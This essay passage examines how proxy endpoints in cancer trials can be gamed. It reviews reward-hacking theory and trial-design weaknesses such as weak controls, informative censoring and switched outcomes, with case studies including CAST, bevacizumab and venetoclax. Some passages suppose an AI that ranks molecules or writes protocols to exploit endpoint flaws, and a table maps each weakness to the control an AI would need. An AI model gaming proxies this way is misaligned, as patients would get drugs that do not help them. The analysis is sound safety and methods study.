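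A second trial with a different weakness would help. Suppose it measures overall survival, which the exploiting drugs do not affect, and has the same 80% power. An exploiting drug would then pass it only by chance. The share of passes that are real rises from 48% to 89% in the 1% case, and from 9% to 72% in the 10% case. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends this remedy for noise, using one proxy to choose and another with independent errors to find out how good the choice was. Two trials with the same endpoint share any flaw in that endpoint, even though their chance errors are independent.

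The 1% and the 10% are only illustrations, though real drugs have also met endpoints without lengthening life. A harder search can raise the percentage of candidates that exploit the endpoint. Chemists who choose candidates because of what they know about the disease may seldom happen to pick such a molecule. An AI that ranks millions of molecules by their predicted effect on the endpoint will bring forward both effective and exploiting drugs, and more of whichever kind is easier to find. If it filled the 10,000 places with 500 effective drugs and 5,000 exploiting ones, companies would find five times as many effective drugs as before. But only 9% of the drugs that passed two trials would be effective, and doctors could not tell from the results which ones they were.

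### When is a proxy hackable?

These examples depend on invented numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when is it impossible for a gain on the proxy to come with a loss on the goal? Their answer uses the language of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random. Its value, J, is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

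J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If it earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

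The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight variation of it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy that ranks policies even slightly more coarsely than the true reward is therefore hackable.

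A proxy can rank every treatment correctly and still favour a worse way of assigning them. Suppose three treatments add 0, 6 and 10 months to patients' lives and delay tumour growth by 0, 2 and 10 months. Both measures rank the treatments in the same order. If doctors randomly give the best treatment to 40% of patients and the worst to the rest, patients gain an average of four months of life and four months of tumour delay. If everyone gets the middle treatment, they gain six months of life but only two months of delay. The lottery therefore scores better on tumour delay even though patients gain less life. Some mixture of options will produce this kind of reversal whenever two measures space the options differently. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can take past events into account, and a longer proof for policies that respond only to the current situation.

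The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible situations and actions, that every situation is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It assumes nothing about how the environment responds to what the AI does. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets contain an open set.

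The impossibility result does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as a company's choice from a list of molecules. If doctors had to give all patients the same treatment, the three-treatment example would contain no reversal. The paper proves that a finite set always has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes a degenerate case. However, the proof guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and progression-free survival may not be it.

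The 2026 paper also studies AI systems that plan inside a simulation, as a company might do with simulated trials. With a large set of policies, it is essentially unavoidable that the simulation will rank some pair in the opposite order from reality, and even a finite set offers no general guarantee against this. But the paper shows that serious reversals cannot occur if the system plans only a limited number of steps ahead.

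None of this shows that every trial will be gamed. The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that a search will find it or that the harm will be large. A reversal that shortens patients' lives by one minute counts as much as one that kills them. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which something excellent for the goal scores badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its reward would not reflect the achievement. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". In an earlier experiment they cite, researchers built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors can change the ranking of policies and still be harmless, or even help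 a system learn.

A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, comes closer to what a patient would care about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, they start from a proxy that correlates with the goal under some reference policy, such as current practice, and call it hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the goal than the reference policy. By this standard, an endpoint is good enough if the drug that scores highest on it leaves patients at least as well off as the drugs doctors already use. Whether it does depends on which drugs the search can reach. The same endpoint may be good enough when chemists propose a few dozen candidates a year but not when an AI proposes millions.

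Skalse and colleagues advise developers to use learned rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before using it. In medicine, the trial is normally that validation. If the AI chose the drug for its predicted performance on the trial's endpoint, the trial can still detect luck, but it is no longer an independent check on the endpoint.

### Philosophical objections

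Some philosophers accept that proxies fail but doubt the usual explanation. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which people value several features of the world, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used for it could have raised the score instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that this eventually does great harm under a technical condition they think plausible.

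Neth shows with an example that the condition does not guarantee harm. Two goods matter equally, and the proxy counts only one. If people start with 3 units of each, maximising the counted good leaves them with about 4.25 units of it and none of the other, which is worse than the 6 units they had. If they start with 2 of each, they end at the same point and are slightly better off. Similarly, a harsh cancer drug that only shrinks tumours might leave patients who already have a good treatment worse off and slightly help those who have none. The condition also rules out any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth finds it implausible that proxies could fail only when there is no such limit.

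Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy leaves out something that is still above its minimum, and letting that thing fall to its minimum would make things worse than they are today, whatever happened to the rest. Liver function is a plausible example, because no amount of tumour shrinkage makes up for a liver that has stopped working. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually do more harm than doing nothing, but that point may be a long way off, and we can't tell from the model how far. This is a good argument against telling a very powerful AI to shrink tumours at any cost, but it is less relevant to a company that tests a few drugs, limits their toxicity and counts deaths.

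Neth thinks it is sensible to stop optimising when things start to get worse, but points out that people have to notice the decline, which may come late, and work out whether the optimisation caused it. A control arm helps a great deal in identifying the cause, but only for the outcomes the trial measures and only while it follows the patients.

People can also blame the proxy too quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people should trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction between them before blaming the objective. If a drug disappoints after a successful trial, for example, the endpoint may have been fine and doctors may be giving the wrong dose.

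In the commentary *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, the psychologist Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that proxies should not be classed as failures or successes at all, because most goals are abstract and have several meanings, so no single measure could represent them correctly. The objection is weak where the goal is survival, because a patient either was or was not alive on a given date. It is stronger for a drug that adds three months of life but causes severe nausea throughout. Patients disagree about whether that is a benefit, and a better endpoint would not resolve that disagreement.

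## Which features of a trial protocol can be exploited?

A trial with a good endpoint can still lead to the wrong conclusion, because other decisions in the protocol can change the result while the drug stays the same.

*Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals* (Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad, 2020) examined 187 trials behind 176 FDA approvals from mid-2014 to mid-2019 for four limitations: no randomisation, a weak control arm, no demonstrated gain in overall survival, and misuse of crossover (giving control patients the new drug once their cancer grows). It found at least one in 125 trials (67%). The paper's counts for single features are more useful than this total, which combines very different things. In 64 trials there was no control arm at all, while a missing survival gain is a result, not a design flaw.

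### Who enters the trial

Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2023) note in *Post-progression treatment in cancer randomized trials* that trial patients tend to be younger and fitter than ordinary patients and to tolerate treatment better. The imaginary drug that harmed people with weak kidneys was an extreme case of this problem.

A run-in period selects patients more directly. Everyone takes the drug for a few weeks before randomisation, and only those who tolerate it are randomised. Suppose 1,000 people start the imaginary lung cancer pill and 300 stop because of side effects. The pill adds four months of life in the 700 who remain, but it would shorten life by two months in the other 300. The trial shows a gain of four months, while a doctor who gives the pill to all such patients achieves an average gain of 2.2 months. The pill will also seem to have fewer side effects than it does, because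 the people who couldn't tolerate it were excluded before randomisation.

Trialists often have a good reason to choose patients who are likely to benefit, a practice they call enrichment. If a drug blocks a protein that only some tumours make, giving it to everyone else would expose them to side effects without helping them. Enrichment misleads when doctors then prescribe the drug to the kind of patient the trial left out.

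### What the control patients receive

Hilal and colleagues judged each control arm by the treatment guidelines in force a year before the trial began to enrol. Of the 122 randomised trials designed to show that the new drug was better, 31 (25%) had a weak control. In 22 of these, the control patients went without an active treatment they could have had, for example because the protocol gave them one drug where guidelines recommended two. In the other nine, the protocol restricted the doctor's choice.

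An earlier study by Hilal's group, reported in The ASCO Post's *Control Arm Quality in Randomized Oncology Trials Leading to FDA Approval*, put the figure at 17% for approvals from January 2013 to July 2018. It missed many approvals of new uses for drugs already on the market, so the two figures do not show that control arms got worse.

Readers can easily overlook a restriction on the control treatment. In the ASCENT trial of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for an aggressive form of breast cancer, the control patients received chemotherapy "of the physician's choice". Olivier and Prasad (2021), in *Sacituzumab govitecan in metastatic triple negative breast cancer (TNBC)*, point out that physicians could not choose platinum drugs or anthracyclines. Yet 31% of the control patients had never had a platinum drug, and 17% had never had an anthracycline. Median survival was 12.1 months with the new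 drug and 6.7 months in the control arm. A better control might have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much. Experts also disagreed about the best control. American guidelines recommended platinum only for patients with a BRCA mutation, while an international panel considered it an important option for others too.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for medical research, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, as *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* notes. A common defence from companies that don't is that the best treatment is unavailable in some of the countries where a trial runs, but Hilal and colleagues found that this could explain only three of the 31 weak controls.

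Standards of care also change while a trial is under way. In the BOSTON trial, patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, took two existing drugs with or without a third, selinexor. Defenders of the trial argue that the two-drug control was valid when the trial was designed. *In reply* (Mohyuddin and Meirson, 2026) argues that the control should be judged against the treatment a patient could have had on the day she agreed to take part. This rule protects patients better, but it makes long trials harder to run because a company may have to change the control arm partway through.

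A protocol can weaken a good control drug by lowering its dose. In ASCENT, if a control patient developed a fever with a dangerously low white cell count, the protocol required doctors to reduce her chemotherapy. A patient on the new drug with the same complication kept her full dose and received a growth factor to restore her white cells. The published article referred readers to a different set of dose rules, so only someone who opened the protocol would have noticed the difference.

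Treatment after the cancer grows also affects the result, because overall survival includes the months that patients spend on their next drug. Suppose a company wants to show that patients should take a proven second-line drug from the start. If the control patients never receive it, the trial compares the drug with no drug, when the useful comparison is between taking it early and taking it late. *Postprogression therapy and confounding for the estimated treatment effect on overall survival* (Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues, 2024) cites the ADAURA trial of osimertinib after lung cancer surgery. Only 38.5% of eligible placebo patients received osimertinib when their cancer returned, although doctors already knew that it worked at that stage. The measured survival gain may therefore be larger than the gain from taking the drug early instead of late.

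Crossover can also hide a benefit. In a trial of crizotinib, another lung cancer drug, 84% of the control patients switched to it after their cancer progressed. The hazard ratio for death was 0.76 and not statistically significant. The estimated hazard ratio without switching was 0.35, with a very wide margin of error. Crossover to an unproven drug raises a different problem, which Hilal and colleagues illustrate with a prostate cancer vaccine. Control patients who crossed over to the vaccine got an established chemotherapy later or not at all, so a survival gain could mean either that the vaccine helped or that delaying or missing chemotherapy harmed the controls.

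Olivier, Haslam and Prasad examined how often the later treatment was adequate in 77 trials behind FDA approvals from 2018 to 2020. They could judge only 37 of the trials, because the rest reported too little, and they rated the later treatment substandard in 28 of those. Their standard was the drugs approved in the United States, which is strict for a trial that enrols patients in poorer countries. But it is the right standard for an American doctor who wants to know whether the drug would help her own patients.

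### Scans and blinding

The recorded date of progression is the date of the first scan that shows tumour growth, which on average comes about half a scanning interval after the growth starts. If doctors scan the control patients every eight weeks and the treated patients every twelve, the average delays are four and six weeks, so a useless drug appears to delay progression by two weeks.

A protocol with such different schedules would look suspicious, but the schedules can also diverge by accident. Some protocols schedule scans by treatment cycle. If a toxic drug forces doctors to postpone cycles, the scans are delayed too, but only in the group taking that drug. Scheduling scans by calendar date prevents this.

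Even when both groups are scanned on the same schedule, the size of a benefit remains uncertain. Lesan, Olivier and Prasad (2024), in *Progression-free survival estimates are shaped by specific censoring rules*, discuss a bowel cancer trial with median progression-free survival of 9.2 months in one group and 5.5 in the other. Given the gaps between scans, the true medians lay between 7.4 and 9.2 months in the first group and between 3.7 and 5.5 in the second. More frequent scans would narrow these ranges but would mean more radiation, expense and anxiety for patients.

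Someone then has to read the scan, and a doctor who believes in the new drug may interpret an unclear scan in its favour. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) covers 237 trials that measured tumour progression. In 132 of them, patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking. Only 39 trials blinded the patients and doctors and also had independent, blinded readers assess the primary endpoint.

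The effect of biased reading is less clear. In 36 trials where Brown and colleagues could compare the main analysis with a second one by blinded readers, the two led to the same overall conclusion in 35. Independent readers cannot prevent disappointed patients from leaving the control arm, which may be the more serious effect of broken blinding. There are often practical reasons not to blind a trial. Sham surgery is difficult to justify, and a placebo infusion every three weeks is a burden on someone with a year to live.

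### Margins and early stopping

Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, perhaps because the new drug is cheaper or gentler. The protocol sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the researchers will accept. Suppose the existing drug gives a median survival of 15 months, and the new drug passes if the trial can rule out a hazard ratio above 1.25, which corresponds to a median of 12 months. A slightly worse drug, with a true ratio of 1.05 and a median of 14.3 months, will pass four times out of five if the trial records about 1,030 deaths.

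If the next company uses that drug as its control and the same thing happens twice more, the median falls to 13 months although every trial succeeded. Careless conduct also helps a drug pass this kind of trial. When many patients in both groups skip their pills, the groups' results become more alike, which makes it easier to show that the new drug is not much worse than the control. Non-inferiority margins have mattered little for American cancer drugs so far, since only one of the 123 randomised trials in the Hilal study used one, but they would appeal to a company with a copy of an existing drug.

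Most large trials let an independent committee look at the results before the trial ends. One ethical reason for this is that if the drug clearly works, the control patients should have it. But each look is another chance for a useless drug to appear effective by luck. If the committee checks the results of such a drug's trial five times, and the trial stops whenever p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Competent protocols prevent this by requiring a much smaller p-value at the early looks.

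The stricter threshold controls false successes, but the trials that stop early still exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a drug's true hazard ratio is 0.8, and the committee may stop the trial after 200 deaths if p is below 0.005. With so few deaths, a result that significant requires an observed ratio of about 0.67 or lower. About one such trial in nine would stop early, and every one would overstate the benefit. ASCENT stopped early on its committee's advice, and its primary endpoint was progression-free survival, which Olivier and Prasad warn is more prone to this exaggeration than overall survival.

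### Censoring

Statisticians call censoring informative when the patients who are censored would have fared differently from those who remain under observation. Informative censoring can make a treatment appear beneficial when it has no effect.

Suppose a drug that does not work is tested in a trial with 100 patients in each group, and 50 patients in each group would progress within six months. Unpleasant side effects lead 20 of the 50 treated patients who would have progressed to leave the trial immediately, and the statisticians censor them. Of the remaining 80 treated patients, 30 progress, so the drug appears to leave 62.5% of patients progression-free, compared with 50% in the control group. With the same proportions and about 260 patients in each group, the trial would show a statistically significant benefit four times out of five.

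Patients can also leave the control group. If 20 control patients who would have stayed well drop out to look for a better treatment, 50 of the remaining 80 progress, and only 37.5% appear progression-free. If 20 patients leave each group in these ways, the comparison is 62.5% against 37.5%, and a reviewer who compared only the censoring rates would find nothing wrong. Olivier and Prasad describe this problem in *Equal censoring but still informative*.

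*Reanalysis of Urothelial Cancer Chemoimmunotherapy Trials With Differential Censoring* (Meirson, Ofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a trial's result can depend on the patients who leave it. Three trials with similar designs added an immunotherapy drug to chemotherapy for advanced cancer of the bladder and urinary tract. All three reported longer progression-free survival, but only CheckMate901, which tested nivolumab, also reported longer overall survival, and the FDA approved that combination.

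The team reconstructed the follow-up of all 2,162 patients from the published survival curves and compared how many patients each group had lost. In CheckMate901, the chemotherapy group had up to 7.1 percentage points more censoring in the survival analysis. The share of patients who died differed between the groups by almost the same amount, 63.5% against 56.6%. When the team assumed that the extra censored patients would have lived as long as the longest survivors in their group, the hazard ratio for death rose from 0.77 to 0.95 and was no longer significant.

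The progression results were less robust. In the two trials where patients knew their treatment, the control groups had over 30 percentage points more censoring when the gap was widest, and the benefit disappeared after the adjustment. In the third trial, where patients did not know whether they were getting the immunotherapy, the gap was 9 points and the benefit remained. Meirson and colleagues suggest that control patients who knew they had missed the new drug left to seek it elsewhere, and that those who succeeded were probably fitter and better informed.

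This shows that the survival result depends on what happened to roughly 20 people in a group of 304. It does not show that nivolumab fails to lengthen life, because the assumption about the missing patients is severe. It is unlikely that all of them would have lived as long as the longest survivors, and the team did not know why any of them had left.

In RASolute 302, a trial from this year of the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, 38 of the 252 patients assigned to chemotherapy withdrew without receiving it, compared with 7 of the 248 assigned to the drug. The oncologist John Burke argues in *Are the RASolute 302 Results Overstated for Daraxonrasib in PDAC?* (Targeted Oncology, 2026) that this imbalance may have inflated the benefit, though he does not dispute that the drug is valuable. Median survival was 13.2 months with the drug and 6.7 with chemotherapy. Even if all 38 would have outlived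 every other control patient, the control median would rise only to about 8.5 months, assuming a steady death rate. Dropouts could therefore explain part of the difference but hardly all of it.

The choice of censoring rules can also change a trial's result. Lesan and colleagues describe a lymphoma trial, SYMPATICO, that reported its results under two sets of rules. The trialists' rules censored patients without progression at their last visit. The rules that the FDA favours also censored anyone who had started another cancer treatment or missed two visits before progressing. Median progression-free survival in the control group was 22 months under both sets, but in the treated group it was 32 months under the trialists' rules and 43 under the FDA's. Lesan and colleagues argue that side effects most likely made frail patients miss visits, so the FDA's rules removed people who were about to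 progress. The hazard ratio changed only from 0.65 to 0.60. A median can increase by many months when the survival curve is nearly flat near 50%, so the eleven extra months exaggerate how much the rules changed the overall comparison.

Most trials do not have a large imbalance in censoring. In *Association of differential censoring with survival and suboptimal control arms*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 146 phase 3 cancer trials that had succeeded on a surrogate endpoint. They found markedly more censoring in the control group in 16% of the trials and in the treated group in 10%. Of the trials that lost more control patients, 46% also had a weak control arm, compared with 20% of the balanced trials. That makes sense, because patients have more reason to leave when they could get a better treatment elsewhere.

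Readers often cannot check a trial's censoring. According to The Cancer Letter's *Study raises concerns about clinical trial bias from undisclosed censoring* (2021), the publications of 33 of 81 trials behind FDA approvals did not make clear why or how the researchers had censored patients. In *Censoring in trials testing immunotherapy in advanced cancers* (2026), Vitale, Di Maio and colleagues could find the censoring rates they needed for fewer than 40% of 140 trials.

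The FDA sees more than journal readers do, because companies send it data on individual patients. In 2019 it declined to approve quizartinib, a leukaemia drug, partly because the share of patients lost early was over 10 percentage points higher in the control group than in the quizartinib group. The FDA has also tested results by counting every early dropout as a progression. In the worked example, this gives 50 progressions in each group, and the false benefit disappears. The test is deliberately harsh on the new drug, so a good drug with troublesome side effects could fail it.

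The dispute over selinexor shows how hard such disagreements are to settle without individual patient data. Mohyuddin and Meirson report that by seven months the selinexor group in the BOSTON trial had 10 percentage points more censoring than the control group. The trial's defenders reply that the censored patients had responded to treatment better than the others. But the censored patients include everyone who was still doing well when the trial ended, so their better response is weak evidence about the people who left early. Stronger evidence comes from a trial in China with an identical design, which did not reach statistical significance.

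### Subgroups and switched outcomes

A drug that fails overall may still appear to work in women, in smokers or in patients over 65. If researchers test a useless drug in 20 independent subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result will significantly favour it. Having several primary endpoints creates the same problem if success on any of them counts, but a protocol can solve it by requiring a smaller p-value for each. Subgroup results can also be real, and ignoring them could deny patients a drug that suits their tumours. Hilal and colleagues note that the FDA approved afatinib for some rare lung cancer mutations based on a subset of patients whom researchers had picked out from several trials after the fact.

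Researchers can also change what they measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. It checked each published article for the outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance, taking these from the protocol if it was public and otherwise from a trial registry. If the researchers had declared a change, *COMPare* counted the outcome as correctly reported.

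Despite this allowance, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, over five per trial. On average, a trial had about 12 planned secondary outcomes. If a drug does nothing and the outcomes are independent, researchers who can choose what to report after seeing the results have a 26% chance of finding at least one outcome among 12 that significantly favours the drug.

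COMPare sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and they published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* explained that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited.

The study does not show how many of these changes made a drug look better. Some secondary outcomes may have been left out because they were uninteresting and journals have limited space. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that gives a rough idea. In the eight studies that had examined the question, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. Switching outcomes in a journal article also misleads doctors more than it misleads the FDA, which has the protocol.

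### Design choices, poor practice and fraud

Most of these features are lawful. A company may exclude frail patients, set a generous margin or scan every twelve weeks if it says so and the regulator and an ethics committee accept the plan. It is poor practice to leave readers unable to tell what happened, for example by omitting the censoring rules from an article or presenting a new outcome as the planned one. Fraud requires deception about the facts, such as inventing a scan date or recording a patient whose disease progressed as one who moved away. Changing the primary endpoint is legitimate if the company does so before anyone has seen the results and declares the change. Changing it afterwards without saying so is at least poor practice, and lying about the timing is fraud. Motives are hard to establish from documents, and COMPare did not comment on them in its letters.

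Lawful choices that each have a small effect can together make a useless drug appear to work. Suppose four of them each lower the drug's hazard ratio by 7%. A trial would need about 6,000 events to detect the effect of any one. If the effects multiply, the four together give a ratio of 0.75, which a trial can detect with about 370 events. Each choice might have a respectable reason, and a reviewer who considered them one at a time might accept them all.

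An AI that wrote the protocol could search for such combinations, but some of the weaknesses are open to an AI with less control.

| Feature | What a reviewer can see | The least an AI would need to control |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and run-in | The rules, but not how excluded patients would have fared | The protocol |
| Weak control arm | The control drug, which the reviewer must compare with guidelines of the time | The protocol |
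| Dose and later treatment | Dose rules in the full protocol; later treatment in about half of trials | The protocol |
| Timing of scans | The planned schedule; actual dates only in individual data | The treatment, if side effects delay scans |
| Broken blinding | Whether the trial was blinded, but rarely whether patients guessed | The treatment, if side effects give it away |
| Non-inferiority margin | The margin and the reasons for it | The protocol |
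| Early stopping | The planned looks and the stated reason for stopping | The protocol; the data, to pick a lucky moment |
| Informative censoring | Often the rates, seldom the reasons | The treatment, if side effects drive out frail patients |
| Subgroups and several endpoints | The planned analyses, but not those that someone tried and dropped | The protocol or the report |
| Switched outcomes | The mismatch, if the original plan is public | The report |

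Letting the AI choose only the molecule, while people write the protocol and keep the records, prevents it from exploiting most of the listed weaknesses, but not those that work through side effects. Suppose a company trains an AI on past trials to predict which molecules will improve progression-free survival. If some of the successful drugs had early side effects that made frail patients drop out, so that their later progression was not counted, the AI may learn to favour molecules with the same side effects. It could do this without any information about censoring, and the company's staff could follow their protocol exactly without noticing.

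## How often do drugs meet a trial endpoint without helping patients live longer or better?

A trial with a fair control arm, blinded doctors and complete follow-up can still favour a drug that improves only a surrogate endpoint and helps nobody. The FDA has approved some cancer drugs early based on surrogate endpoints. Of those with finished follow-up trials, only about half turned out to help patients live longer or better. Occasionally a drug has improved the surrogate endpoint even though patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not.

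### What makes a surrogate valid?

Longer survival among patients who do well on a surrogate is weak evidence that the surrogate is valid, though people often cite it. Suppose half the patients in a trial are fit and live for 18 months, while the other half are frail and live for six. If a drug shrinks tumours only in the fit patients and lengthens nobody's life, the patients who responded will still live three times as long as the others.

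A better test uses many trials. For each trial, researchers work out how much the drug changed the surrogate and how much it changed survival, then check whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival.

The two methods can give opposite answers. NEJM Journal Watch describes an analysis of 14 randomised trials with 12,567 lung cancer patients. Patients whose tumours responded died at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.4). Across the trials, a drug's effect on the response rate accounted for 89% of the variation in its effect on progression-free survival, but neither effect predicted the drug's effect on overall survival. With only 14 trials, the analysis could have missed a weak link. In an interview with Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology, the oncologist Ian Tannock said that a few studies had found a correlation,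 but that progression-free survival generally seems to be a poor surrogate for overall survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. In practice, researchers check four conditions: the treatment changes the surrogate, the treatment changes the true outcome, the surrogate predicts the true outcome, and the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. The last condition can be written as

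P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate result and Z is the treatment the patient received. In other words, once a doctor knows how a patient's tumour has behaved, knowing which treatment she took should not improve the prediction of how long she will live. Suppose that 10% of control patients whose cancer has not grown after six months die during the following year. If the drug works only by slowing the cancer, about 10% of such patients in the treated group should die too. If 20% do, the drug is probably harming them in some other way.

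Researchers can rarely confirm this condition. A trial that finds no leftover effect may have been too small to detect one. The standard also requires a drug already known to change survival, and the result for that drug may not hold for the next one.

A causal diagram shows why. Draw one arrow from the drug to the growth of the tumour and another from the growth of the tumour to the length of the patient's life. If there are no other arrows, slowing the tumour can only help. Now add an arrow directly from the drug to the length of life, to stand for everything else the drug does in the body, such as weakening the immune system. The total effect is then roughly

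change in survival = b × (change in surrogate) + c

where b is the life gained for each month of delay in tumour growth, and c is the effect through the direct arrow. If b is 0.5, a drug that delays growth by four months adds two months of life. If the same drug causes infections that cost three months on average, patients die a month earlier than they would have without it, and their scans look better in the meantime.

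Prentice's last condition in effect requires c to be zero. Comparisons across trials do not require this. They estimate b and show how much c has varied among the drugs tested so far. If c has usually fallen between minus two and plus two months, a new drug must delay growth by more than four months for us to be confident that it lengthens life. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. Its reliability depends on how closely the new drug resembles those already tested.

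### The heart-rhythm drugs

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, which seemed a sensible way to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

All 2,309 patients in the trial first took one of three drugs. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drug suppressed were then randomised to either that drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already succeeded on the surrogate. After an average of ten months, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives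 the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Without a control arm, doctors would probably have missed this. Some people die in the year after a heart attack whatever they take, so a death rate of 8% would not have looked unusual. Monitoring for side effects would not have helped much either, because fainting, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on placebo.

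CAST does not show whether suppressing the beats was useless, or whether it helped a little but the drugs did more harm in some other way. It also does not show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have stretched the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In the E2100 trial, which had no placebo, 722 people with advanced breast cancer took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled the median time until the cancer grew, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

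The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but in February 2008 the agency granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate while it gathers more evidence. Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapies and did use a placebo. The delay in tumour growth fell to about one to three months, and neither trial showed longer survival. In pooled data from all three trials, covering 2,447 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 months without it.

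In November 2011 the head of the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer. The drug could cause dangerously high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines, and nobody had shown that it made patients live longer or feel better. The manufacturer argued that bevacizumab worked better with paclitaxel than with other chemotherapies. Some patients told an FDA hearing that the drug was keeping them alive. They may have been right, since a drug can have an average effect of zero while helping some patients and harming others, but no one had found a way to tell in advance who would benefit.

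European regulators reviewed much the same evidence and kept the combination with paclitaxel on the market. The two agencies disagreed mainly about how much a delay in tumour growth matters if survival does not change, and how much to trust the one trial that found a long delay.

### Venetoclax in myeloma

The BELLINI trial's result is harder to blame on poor methods. The trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. All were given two standard drugs, and two-thirds were randomly assigned to take venetoclax as well, while the rest took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking venetoclax, and an independent committee judged when each patient's cancer had progressed.

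In a myeloma trial, venetoclax improved early measures of benefit, but patients taking it died at a higher rate than those on placebo. In an analysis that FDA (2019) published with a warning to doctors, median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. The response rates were 82% and 68%. Sensitive tests found no remaining cancer cells in 13.4% of venetoclax patients and 1.0% of placebo patients. However, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%), a hazard ratio of 2.03. The FDA stopped further enrolment in the trial and suspended enrolment in other myeloma trials of the drug.

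Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progressions, but progressions usually outnumber deaths, so it can improve a lot even when more patients die before their cancer grows. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. In the control group, the cancer grows in 50 patients and five others die before it grows, which makes 55 events. In the treated group, it grows in 25 and 12 others die first, which makes 37. The drug does much better on this endpoint, although more than twice as many patients died without their cancer growing.

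The overall rates of side effects gave little warning of the extra deaths in the venetoclax group. About 87% of patients in each group had severe side effects, and 28% of the venetoclax patients had serious infections, compared with 27% of the others. The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* attributes the extra deaths to infections. More of the patients who had infections died in the venetoclax group.

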